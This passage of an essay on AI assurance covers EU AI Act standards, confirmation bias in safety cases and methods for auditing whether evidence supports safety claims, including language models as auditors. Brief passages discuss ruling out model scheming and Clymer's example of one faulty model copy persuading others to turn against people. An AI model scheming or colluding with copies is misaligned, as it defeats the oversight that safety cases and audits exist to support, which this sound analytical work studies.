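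The British standards body, BSI (2026), explained in a webinar why a new standard was necessary. Article 17 of the Act lists duties, and existing standards "do not map to that obligation set as written". For example, Article 17 requires a compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 or the general quality standard ISO 9001 that provides this strategy. BSI sells training and certification, so it may benefit from demand for a new standard, but anyone can check its comparison against the texts.

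Readers could mistake two annexes in the new standard, taken together, for proof that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfies the AI Act. The contents page of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists one annex on how the standard corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 and another on how it relates to the Act. The presumption of conformity applies to companies that follow EN 18286, and a correspondence between two standards doesn't show that a company following one has followed the other. EN 18286 also doesn't solve the lender's problem, because a good quality management system doesn't establish that the data for one credit scorer meets Article 10.

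According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a European committee is also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Its name would then begin with "EN", like that of EN 18286. This may cause more confusion, because the adopted standard would create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cited it in the Official Journal.

Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. This is slightly too strong, since the audit behind the certificate may have produced records the lender can use. The error is to treat the certificate as a substitute for the evidence the lender still lacks.

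### When crosswalks are worth having

The lender should not have to write three separate records of where its training data came from. Butt and colleagues estimate that a transport operator handling the three AI documents separately would need to produce 37 documents of its own, and that 20 shared ones could replace them. Across their four invented deployments, the saving ranged from 25% to 50%. They used their own judgement to estimate how many documents separate programmes would produce, and no operator has confirmed the numbers, but some saving seems very likely.

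A crosswalk is also useful because it reveals gaps. If the lender's table shows that nothing in its ISO/IEC 42001 work covers conformity assessment, the lender knows to address that next. NIST runs a public programme that collects mappings in a standard format so that people and software can compare them.

A mapping can also show clearly where standards overlap only in part. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) compares 31 items from the Act with a separate set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. Saxton marks 17 as met directly, 13 as met in part and one as out of scope, and gives a confidence level for each. Saxton also discloses drafting the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewing it personally the next day. Readers can therefore see that the review was not independent and decide how far to rely on the mapping.

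The dates matter because the law keeps changing. Butt and colleagues say the Act's high-risk duties start in August 2026, but note a proposal to delay them. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to Dhiman, the duties now begin in December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Dhiman's August paper describes harmonised standards as still to come, but EN 18286 became one two months later.

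## Does writing a case for safety bias its authors and reviewers?

Most of the errors that reviewers have documented in developers' judgments of their evidence make a system look safer or more compliant than the evidence shows. If carelessness were the only cause, developers would understate their evidence about as often as they overstated it. Reviewers look harder for overstatements, which explains some of the imbalance. Many safety engineers suspect that confirmation bias is another cause. People tend to seek, notice and trust evidence for what they already believe or want to show, so someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may become convinced that it is, even if it isn't.

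### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011, reissued by MIT in 2016), she argues that people can always produce evidence that a system is safe, since even a dangerous aircraft lands safely on most days. People who set out to show safety concentrate on that evidence and read ambiguous results as signs of safety. If they set out to show that the system was dangerous, they would collect different evidence and interpret it differently. In hazard analysis, an older practice, engineers look for danger. They start with an accident, such as a fire beside a fuel pipe, and work backwards through the ways it could happen.

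After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies". He made the same criticism of Goal Structuring Notation, in which the author puts the conclusion in the top box of a diagram and works down to the evidence. He warned engineers to make sure that "logic drives the answer, not vice-versa".

Leveson thinks the bias also spreads to reviewers. As the safety researcher Andrew Rae (2014) summarised her view on an engineers' mailing list, a regulator who reads an argument for safety starts to think like its author instead of acting as an adversary. Such a regulator checks the points the author chose to make and may not notice a hazard the author never thought of.

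In the same discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) defended the alternative, in which the regulator prescribes a process. She argued that confirmation bias does not arise when engineers must follow a specific process, because they don't choose what to tell the regulator and can't ignore negative evidence.

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod aircraft accident. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe. It notes that Haddon-Cave's accident report named safety cases as a major contributor. The criticism is fair, but the accident is weak evidence against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave identified seven factors, beginning with design decisions in the 1960s. The outsourced safety case was one of them, and he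 still recommended keeping safety cases. The accident also doesn't show that a team with the same budget and the same faith in the aircraft would have done better by doing only a hazard analysis.

### What defenders of safety cases answer

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) answers Leveson that a good safety case also covers why the system might be unsafe. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes an argument built on risk. The people who write the safety case have to show that they identified every risk, put controls in place and will keep checking that the controls work. Independent assessors then challenge what they wrote. On this account, hazard analysis is part of a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some of the other objections because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers write safety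 cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism.

These replies describe what authors ought to do, so they don't address Leveson's prediction of what authors will do. Authors can list every hazard and still explain each one away. Tim Kelly called the result the "Apologetic Safety Case". In such a case, authors typically admit that something doesn't quite work as intended, then say why that is acceptable, which spares the developer an expensive redesign. The Nimrod safety case's authors recorded the risk of fire from the hot duct, and the team responsible then classed it as "Tolerable".

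That classification is also a problem for Leveson's remedy, because it was a step in a process. A regulator can require engineers to assess every hazard, but they still have to judge how likely and severe each one is, and they can do so with a conclusion in mind.

Ladkin challenged her with an example from civil aviation, where the US regulator authorises certain engineers, often employees of the manufacturer, to approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf. If confirmation bias is such a big problem, he asked, why don't these engineers suffer from it "in spades"? His example was weakened in 2020, when a US House committee reported on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and concluded that delegating approvals to Boeing's staff created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers. But this doesn't show that Leveson was right about safety cases, since Boeing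 was following a prescribed certification process and not writing a safety case.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the mailing list, reports from practice that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases. Its author sees no systematic bias in how assessors handle the safety cases. That is one person's impression, and people are poor at noticing a bias they share, but it suggests that the format may matter less than who chooses the evidence.

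Leveson's alternative is not yet available for frontier AI. A regulator can prescribe a process only if somebody knows which steps would reveal the danger, and AI developers are still working out what to test.

### Where bias can enter

Bias can affect a safety case through the choice of claim, before anyone runs a test. Haddon-Cave observed that safety cases written merely for compliance tend to "give the answer which the customer or designer wants". Suppose an AI developer plans to claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, but the early results are worrying. The developer might instead claim that the model adds little to what a novice could find online. The new claim may be true, and even better than the first, but the developer chose it because it allowed the release.

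The choice of tests can have the same effect. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who objects to safety cases, worries that people are building tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change what anyone does if they were bad. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when none is warranted, and find it in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work.

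Developers can also bias a result by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's assistant asks it 300 new questions, finds a dangerous answer, rewords the assistant's instructions and tries again with another 300. If the true rate of dangerous answers is 1% and the rewording makes no difference, each run has about a 5% chance of producing no dangerous answers. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one such clean run is about 40%. A supplier that stopped at the first clean run and reported only that run would appear to have ruled out a 1% failure rate. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because it is reasonable to change the instructions after a failure and there is no obvious reason to test again after a clean run.

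Selective follow-up is harder to spot, because it can bias a result even when every correction is right. Anthropic's staff survey had this weakness, since the company went back only to people whose answers implied more risk. The same thing can happen with an automated grader. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, but the grader wrongly passes five failures and wrongly fails five successes. The errors cancel, so the reported score is still 30. If the developer rechecks only the passes because they are alarming, it will correct five real mistakes and report 25.

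Review is the last safeguard, but Sujan and colleagues found that safety engineers had historically put more effort into writing safety cases than into reviewing them. In many of the six industries they studied, the criteria for accepting a safety case were poorly defined, and they warned that this could overwhelm regulators who were already short of staff. A reviewer without clear criteria is more likely to be swayed by how convincing the document sounds. One who depends on the author for money or access also has a reason not to object. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see its evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its February report, but METR still published its objections.

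### What experiments show

Psychologists have studied confirmation bias mostly in people with no connection to engineering. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted, and after reading both studies, both groups said they held their original views more strongly.

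Lord, Lepper and Preston tested two remedies for bias in 1984. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which did little. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study they were evaluating the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This instruction, known as considering the opposite, worked much better. In another experiment, participants chose interview questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality. Prompting them to think about the opposite personality again reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

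AI developers could easily ask themselves how they would have treated the opposite result. After o3 scored high on its biology tests, for example, OpenAI's staff could have asked whether they would have cited low scores as evidence that the model was safe.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this bias. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that described the same experiment with different results. The reviewers judged the paper much more harshly when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. Reviewers also miss many errors even when they have no stake in the conclusion. In 2008 Schroter and colleagues reported sending some 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers that each contained nine major errors, inserted deliberately. The reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average in the first paper,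 and training helped only slightly.

None of this evidence measures how much bias writing a safety case adds. The students spent a short time on a subject they felt strongly about, while engineers may spend years on a system, with colleagues who can correct them. The journal reviewers did work similar to assessing safety cases, but they had no regulator's powers and could not question the authors in person.

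There is little direct evidence about this bias in safety cases. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have "demonstrated" that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. That is a strong word, given that a year later Sujan and colleagues were still calling for controlled experiments on whether safety cases work at all. The closest thing to a test of reviewers is the 2006 study in which two reviewers looked for fallacies in three published safety cases and often marked different passages. But the safety cases contained no planted errors, so the study can't show how many faults both reviewers missed.

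A better experiment would give several teams the same system, with known hazards built into it. Some would write a safety case and others would argue that the system was dangerous, and the researchers would count the hazards each team found. They could then give the safety cases to reviewers and see whether the reviewers noticed what was missing.

### Would AI developers reason better without safety cases?

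Greenblatt applies Leveson's argument to AI. He expects writing safety cases to make researchers reason worse ("bad epistemic effects"), because it puts them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer companies to publish reports on risk.

Joshua Clymer, who led one of the papers that introduced safety cases to AI, expects by contrast that most of their value will come from making researchers think more clearly. In an example from his own work, a model might have a fault too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. If the fault turned one copy of the model against people, that copy might persuade the others to do the same. Clymer concluded that developers will probably need a mix of models that don't all share the same faults. He says he was thinking about this only because he was considering how to write a full safety case.

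The two views are compatible, because writing a safety case could sharpen one person's thinking and distort another's. Clymer was working out what would have to be true for a model to be safe, and he had no release date to meet. Greenblatt's concern applies most strongly to an employee whose company needs the model to be judged safe.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies can make strong enough safety cases in time. In 2025 he estimated that if a company built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, frontier companies would have less than a 20% chance of making "high-assurance" safety cases for it. By this he meant a thorough argument that others could audit, perhaps showing that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was under 0.25%. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments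 and rule out scheming. Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence might only bring the probability of scheming down to about 3%, so the company would need other arguments to reduce the risk by another factor of 12.

Clymer is more hopeful about what is possible in principle. He thinks developers could be more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe, or perhaps more than 95% after a couple of years of careful research. They would start with a model they had good reason to trust, use it to help build and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat. But if each of ten steps had an independent 1% chance of failing, the developers could be only about 90% confident in the whole chain. Even 95% is far below the 99.75% that Greenblatt's threshold implies, and Clymer does not expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least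 five years. He and Greenblatt therefore largely agree about the near future, and OpenAI seems to agree with them, since it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

Greenblatt did not expect a company to stop just because it couldn't make the argument. A pause long enough to solve these problems might last many years, and the company would fall hopelessly behind its competitors. He thought a relatively responsible company probably shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its own models to reduce the danger from less careful companies.

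If he is right, bias will be worst when safety cases matter most. A company that has to present a safety argument, can't honestly make a strong one and won't delay its model can only adjust the argument. Considering the opposite would do little about that pressure, because it helps people who want to reach the right answer. One anonymous expert on safety cases says developers should have to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, because they want to release systems that may be unsafe. I agree that this incentive is a good reason to require the argument, but it is also a reason to have someone besides the developer judge it.

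Clymer agrees with Greenblatt that companies should now report the risks they observe and not try to convince everyone that their systems are safe. Sujan and colleagues similarly thought that safety cases in hospitals would work better as an account of the risks than as a way to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable.

Changing a document's name will not be enough. Anthropic already publishes "Risk Reports", and the February 2026 Risk Report still argues for a reassuring conclusion.

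### Two meanings of "risk case"

Clymer and colleagues wanted reviewers to consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. A risk case is a written argument that the system is unsafe, much like the prosecution's case in a trial. This resembles considering the opposite, except that a different person does it. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD rejected risk cases and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases.

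The MOD's reasons for rejecting Haddon-Cave's recommendation to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" support little of this objection. The MAA External Audit Panel records them in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, its audit of the military aviation regulator that the MOD set up after the Nimrod inquiry. The MOD believed that "name changes will add confusion". It pointed out that people in defence and civilian industry already used and understood the old term, and said it could achieve the same purpose without the new one.

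The MOD accepted most of the substance of Haddon-Cave's proposals. For military aircraft, it adopted his definition of a risk case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", but kept the name "safety case". ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British standard for how far an operator must reduce a risk. The MOD also agreed to involve front-line crews and, in principle, to take over the writing of safety cases from industry, though it would still rely on manufacturers for the initial one covering the design. By 2012 the auditors found crews increasingly involved, but they had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

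Haddon-Cave's definition also shows that he and Clymer proposed different things. Haddon-Cave's risk case is a better safety case under another name, and whoever writes it still concludes that the risks are under control. Clymer's risk case is a written argument that an AI system is dangerous. The MOD's decision about a name is therefore no evidence against giving reviewers such an argument, and Haddon-Cave's recommendation is not a precedent for doing so.

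Someone writing a risk case, which argues that a model is dangerous, has a reason to look for hazards the safety case left out, rerun tests that came back clean and recheck low scores as well as high ones. But that person will be biased too, since anyone can find some evidence that a powerful model is dangerous. A weak risk case would also prove little, because its author may have lacked time, skill or access to the model. A developer that hired the author could cause all three problems, perhaps unintentionally, and then cite the weak risk case as further evidence that its model was safe.

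## How can an auditor check that the evidence fits the claim?

The test results in a safety case are usually accurate, so a fault is more likely to lie in the bridging premise that connects them to the claim. The author may never have written that premise down. Safety engineers and AI researchers have proposed several methods for exposing it. Most were originally meant for authors, but an auditor can apply the same steps to a finished document.

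### A separate argument for each link

Safety cases are hard to audit partly because their authors argue two things at once, that the system is safe and that their tests and analyses are good enough to show it. In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the two. Under their method, the author does the following:

1. Write a safety argument that covers only the hazards and what controls them.
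2. Mark each point where the reader has to take something on trust, for example that a test result supports a claim, or that several small claims add up to a larger one.
3. Write a confidence argument for each marked point, giving the reasons to accept it, the gaps in knowledge that remain and why those gaps are tolerable.

In the hospital supplier's safety case, one mark would fall between the 300 clean answers and the claim that the assistant is "safe for dosing questions". At that mark, the supplier would have to explain why the test questions resemble the ones staff ask, and disclose any staff questions the test left out. An auditor could see immediately if the explanation was missing. But a supplier can write a weak confidence argument as easily as a weak safety argument, so the auditor still has to judge the argument for each link between evidence and claim, and a large safety case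 may contain hundreds of these links.

### Removing doubts one by one

All safety engineers question their own arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that they often don't record their doubts, and recommends writing them into the safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein had already built a method on this idea, eliminative argumentation, which they set out in full in 2015. The person writing the safety case states a claim, lists every defeater (reason for doubt) that anyone can think of, and gains confidence in the claim by finding evidence that removes each one.

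They sort defeaters by what each one attacks. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a nurse's report that the assistant recommended ten times the right dose. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as careless grading of the answers. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The hospital's web search update is an example, because the 300 answers were safe but came from different software.

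Sorting defeaters this way is useful because authors tend to defend the evidence when the weak point is its connection to the claim. For example, the supplier could show that it graded the 300 answers carefully, but that would not resolve a doubt about the update.

Goodenough and his colleagues also proposed a score. If an argument has five defeaters and the author has resolved three, its score is 3|5. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A supplier could also improve its score by listing trivial defeaters and resolving them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a better rule, under which confidence also depends on how serious the defeaters are, but neither rule can show that the author has listed them all.

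### What the evidence measured and what it means

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 framework, ask the author to write two claims where most safety cases have one. The *measured claim* states what the evidence is, and the *useful claim* states what it means. For aircraft software, the measured claim might be that tests reached a required level of coverage and found no faults, and the useful claim that the program contains no code that can never run. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise the framework, the author then has to do several things:

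1. Explain why the measured claim supports the useful one, and weigh how strongly it does.
2. Make the other steps of the argument deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and write any condition this requires as a claim of its own.
3. Search for defeaters, including by writing a counter-case that argues the opposite.
4. Refute each defeater or record it as a risk that someone has decided to accept.

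The finished argument should be so sound that no credible new information would change the judgement. Few arguments about language models could meet that standard because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, AI assurance lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". Even an author who honestly states both the measured claim and the useful one may have little to connect them. Bloomfield and Rushby have promoted structured safety cases for decades and have an interest in their own framework, but this admission does not help their case for it.

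When Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on a safety case about cyberattacks, they found that it set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so its users have to decide. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also describes what to do with a doubt that nobody can resolve. In its example, there was evidence that a developer's process could detect a problem, but doubt about whether it would do so in time. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to weigh only the evidence about detection and set aside the doubt about timing. That is reasonable if the doubt is recorded elsewhere as an accepted risk. A reader who saw only the weight of the evidence would overrate the argument, so an auditor should check that the final list of accepted risks includes the doubt.

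### Three questions about a benchmark

For policymakers who need a quicker check, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It also suggests first deciding whether the claim is about a *criterion* such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, or a *construct* such as intelligence, which it can't. "Safe" is also a construct, so an auditor should ask the hospital's supplier which measurable things the word stands for.

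Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Developers have cited high scores on it for claims of very different breadth:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | What Salaudeen and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported |
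| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Needs more evidence, such as open-ended questions and subjects like medicine |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Largely unsupported |

They check five things to decide whether a test matches a claim. The test should cover all the relevant cases, agree with an established standard, measure the intended ability rather than something else, and give results that hold in other settings. The fifth check is what happens when people use the results, such as whether readers will mistake a high score for real expertise. They call their own grades subjective, and another reader could reasonably grade some of them differently. Even so, it would be hard to conclude after these checks that 448 multiple-choice questions had established general reasoning.

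### Would an unsafe system have passed too?

A test can help tell safe systems from unsafe ones only if the two tend to get different results. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Assurance 2.0's measures for weighing evidence include a version of this ratio named after the statistician I. J. Good.

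Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A reviewer who was 90% sure that a system was safe before the test gave it odds of 9 to 1. A pass raises those odds to 9 × 0.95/0.60 = 14.25 to 1, or a probability of about 93%, so the reviewer has learned very little from the test.

The next table shows how the reviewer's belief would change depending on how often unsafe systems pass the test. In every row, safe systems pass 95% of the time and the reviewer starts at 90%.

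| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 93% | 53% |
| 20% | 98% | 36% |
| 5% | 99% | 32% |

The share of unsafe systems that pass, shown in the left-hand column, determines how much a pass should raise a reviewer's belief that a system is safe, and developers seldom report it. A higher pass rate among safe systems would hardly help. If every safe system passed and 60% of unsafe ones still did, a pass would raise the reviewer's belief only to about 94%. A fail on the original test, which 95% of safe systems pass, would reduce it to 53%. A developer that left a fail out of the safety case would therefore be withholding its most informative result.

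An auditor can sometimes estimate how often an unsafe system would pass a test by trying the test on a deliberately unsafe one. The supplier could alter a copy of the assistant so that it gives dangerous doses of five uncommon drugs, then ask it the same 300 questions. If the altered copy passes, the test can't detect faults of that kind. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models serve a similar purpose. The weakness of both methods is that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

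The ratio also depends on which doubt the auditor is testing. An assistant that gives dangerous answers 0.1% of the time is about 15 times as likely to produce 300 clean answers as one that gives them 1% of the time, so the supplier's result distinguishes those two well. But if the doubt is about premature babies and none of the questions mentions one, an assistant that always gets their doses wrong is as likely to pass as one that never does. The ratio is then 1, and the result provides no evidence about those doses. Even without numbers, an auditor can ask whether the result would have been much less likely if the claim were false.

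### Auditing the hospital's assistant

An auditor could combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Write out the claim with its full scope.
2. Write what the evidence shows in the same form.
3. Compare the two on system version, property, conditions, safeguards, elicitation, quantity and date.
4. State the bridging premise.
5. Look for defeaters and try to remove them.
6. Grade how well the evidence fits.
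7. Rewrite the claim as strongly as the evidence allows.

This procedure combines several existing methods. None of the people who developed those methods proposed the procedure in this form, and nobody has tested whether it makes audits more accurate.

Suppose the hospital hires an auditor before it extends the assistant to every ward. The supplier still claims that the assistant is "safe for dosing questions". The auditor asks the supplier and the hospital what that covers, and writes a fuller version: when staff on any ward ask version 2, which can search the web, about a dose during the next year, no more than one answer in 1,000 will put a patient at risk. The hospital had to supply the figure of one in 1,000 because the supplier had never said what level of risk it meant by "safe".

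The auditor then reads the test records and describes them in the same form. In March, version 1, which could not search the web, gave no dangerously wrong dose in reply to 300 questions about adults, as graded by one pharmacist. With both sentences written out, the comparison is mostly clerical:

| | Claim | Evidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2, with web search | Version 1, without it | No |
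| Property | No patient put at risk | No dangerously wrong dose; 20 refusals counted as safe | Partial |
| Conditions | All patients, on every ward | Adults without kidney disease | Partial |
| Safeguards | Filter blocks extreme doses, but perhaps not in text from web pages | Filter on for every answer | Unknown |
| Elicitation | Staff rephrase questions and press for an answer | Testers asked each question once, in full sentences | Partial |
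| Quantity | At most one risky answer in 1,000 | None in 300, which rules out only rates above about one in 100 | No |
| Date | The next 12 months | March, under the dosing guidance of the time | Partial |

Elicitation here means trying to bring out a dangerous answer, by asking the way a tired doctor might at four in the morning.

The bridging premise that joins the two sentences is that if version 1 gave no dangerously wrong dose in reply to 300 questions about adults, then version 2 will put a patient at risk in no more than one answer in 1,000, on any ward. Nobody would accept that premise if it were written out, and the supplier would probably not have tried to defend it. It went unchallenged because the safety case never stated it.

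The auditor still has to look for defeaters, because the comparison covers only differences that someone thought to put in the table. The pharmacist may have missed a wrong dose, so the auditor plants ten wrong doses among the 300 answers and asks a second pharmacist to check them. The second pharmacist finds all ten and no others, which largely removes that doubt. The assistant may also have learned the test questions during training, but the supplier shows that it wrote the questions after training. Two other defeaters remain. In a sample of 100 actual staff questions, 22 concern children or patients with kidney disease, and the records don't show what version 2 does when a web page gives the wrong dose.

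On Goodenough and colleagues' scale, the argument scores 2|4, meaning that two of its four doubts have been resolved. Adding ten easily resolved doubts about spelling and page numbers would raise the score to 12|14 without making patients any safer. The auditor therefore grades the fit in words, writing that the evidence supports a narrower claim about version 1 but not the claim about version 2. Like METR, the auditor keeps that grade separate from any opinion about whether the assistant is safe.

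The auditor can now replace the claim:

The claim "The assistant is safe for dosing questions" could be narrowed to fit its evidence: "In March, testers asked version 1, without web search, 300 dosing questions about adults. It refused to answer 20 and gave no dangerously wrong dose in the rest. If staff ask similar questions about adults, with the dose filter on and the same dosing guidance in force, fewer than about one answer in 100 should contain a dangerously wrong dose (95% upper limit). The tests do not cover children, patients with kidney disease or version 2."

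The new claim is longer and less reassuring, but it still makes a conditional prediction about use, which the evidence supports. An auditor who reported only that version 1 had answered 300 questions would understate that evidence. The hospital could act on the prediction by returning the adult wards to version 1, having a pharmacist check the doses, and asking the supplier for about 3,000 clean, representative answers from version 2 before using that version anywhere else.

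### How often do auditors agree?

The hospital's auditor made several judgements that another auditor might have made differently. Researchers have mostly measured how often auditors agree, which is easier than measuring how often they are right but less useful, since two auditors can make the same mistake.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed when scoring the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Across 30 instances, they gave the same score 60% of the time and differed by more than one level only once. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 with partial credit for near misses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both assessors used a published scoring guide and a fixed copy of the records, so auditors who choose their own criteria would probably agree less.

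The disagreements were mostly about controls that the documents described but that left no separate record to inspect. A document might describe a security scan with no evidence that the software enforced it. After discussing such cases, the researchers gave the lower score. An auditor of a safety case could adopt the same rule, and could ask for the record behind any claim the argument depends on.

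This study covered security controls and had only two assessors, so the 60% is not an estimate for safety cases. The nearest evidence for safety cases is the 2006 study of fallacies, whose two reviewers often marked different passages. They were looking for faults anywhere in the argument, which is harder than scoring a given list of items. The comparison in the hospital audit should be more like scoring a list, while the search for defeaters should be more like looking for faults anywhere.

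### Can language models do the checking?

People who review safety cases often have to search for the argument and evidence before they can assess them, because authors assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites this difficulty, and the expertise that manual review requires, as reasons to try language models as reviewers. How well the models perform probably depends on which part of the audit they do.

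Comparing a statement with its source is one of the more promising parts of an audit to automate. In a 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time when it checked whether medical sources supported the statements that cited them. Newer models are presumably better. A check like this could have found that Anthropic's account of its staff survey left out the word "modest". Software can also look for contradictions within a safety case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a way to turn claims into formal logic so that a program can examine them. However, a consistent safety case may still rest on tests of the wrong version of the model.

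Language models may also be useful for suggesting defeaters. Gohar and colleagues tried this on two systems in 2024 and reported that the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. A person can discard a bad suggestion fairly quickly, so a model can be worth consulting even if it is often wrong. But an auditor might mistake the model's list for a complete one.

Models are less reliable when they make the judgement themselves, even a simple one. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), AI judges decided whether other models' answers refused the request, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77% of the answers. Human labels also needed checking, and perfect agreement between them can be a bad sign. The researchers discarded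 one file of human labels because it repeated another file's labels exactly.

Judging the quality of research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and the other models were not clearly better.

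The human figure of 77% describes how well experts do on pairs of proposals that one of them found easy to judge. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals. When they worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the study counted only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

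Some of the discussions showed that one researcher had misread a proposal. Safety case reviewers could easily copy this part of the study by grading separately, comparing notes and then grading again.

The models' mistakes are also relevant to automating an audit. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. An AI auditor might similarly favour evidence because it is on the same subject as the claim, which is the mistake an auditor most needs to avoid.

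A model that is good at other work may still lack this ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

Models may still be able to audit safety cases despite this result. Choosing the more promising of two research ideas is partly a matter of taste, but deciding whether a test of version 1 supports a claim about version 2 is not. To test this ability directly, researchers could plant faults in safety cases and give the same cases to models and people.

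### Time, money and box-ticking

Careful judgement takes a long time. In the *TASTE* study, the proposals for each group of five questions took four researchers 90 minutes to score and another 60 minutes to discuss. That comes to about 90 hours of work for 135 short proposals. An auditor who spent four hours on each link in a safety case with 200 links would need 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks, and the developer might have released another model by then.

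Auditors therefore have to choose which links to examine closely. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how critical both the decision and the system are. They ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether recovery would be possible. The hospital can go back to version 1 in an afternoon, but it can't undo an overdose, and a slightly wrong dose might go unnoticed for months. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so the links behind that decision deserve more of the auditor's time than those behind a trial with 50 users.

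The developer could save the auditor time by filling in the comparison table, but the audit could then easily become a form-filling exercise. A supplier that wants approval can write "comparable" in every row, and an auditor with 200 links to cover may accept it. *LLMs as Judges* warns that reviewers who struggle to find the argument may check mainly how the document looks. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties could use to examine safety cases for integrity, completeness and consistency. The validator could save a lot of work, but the supplier's original safety case might have passed a completeness check, since it had a claim, a test and a result.

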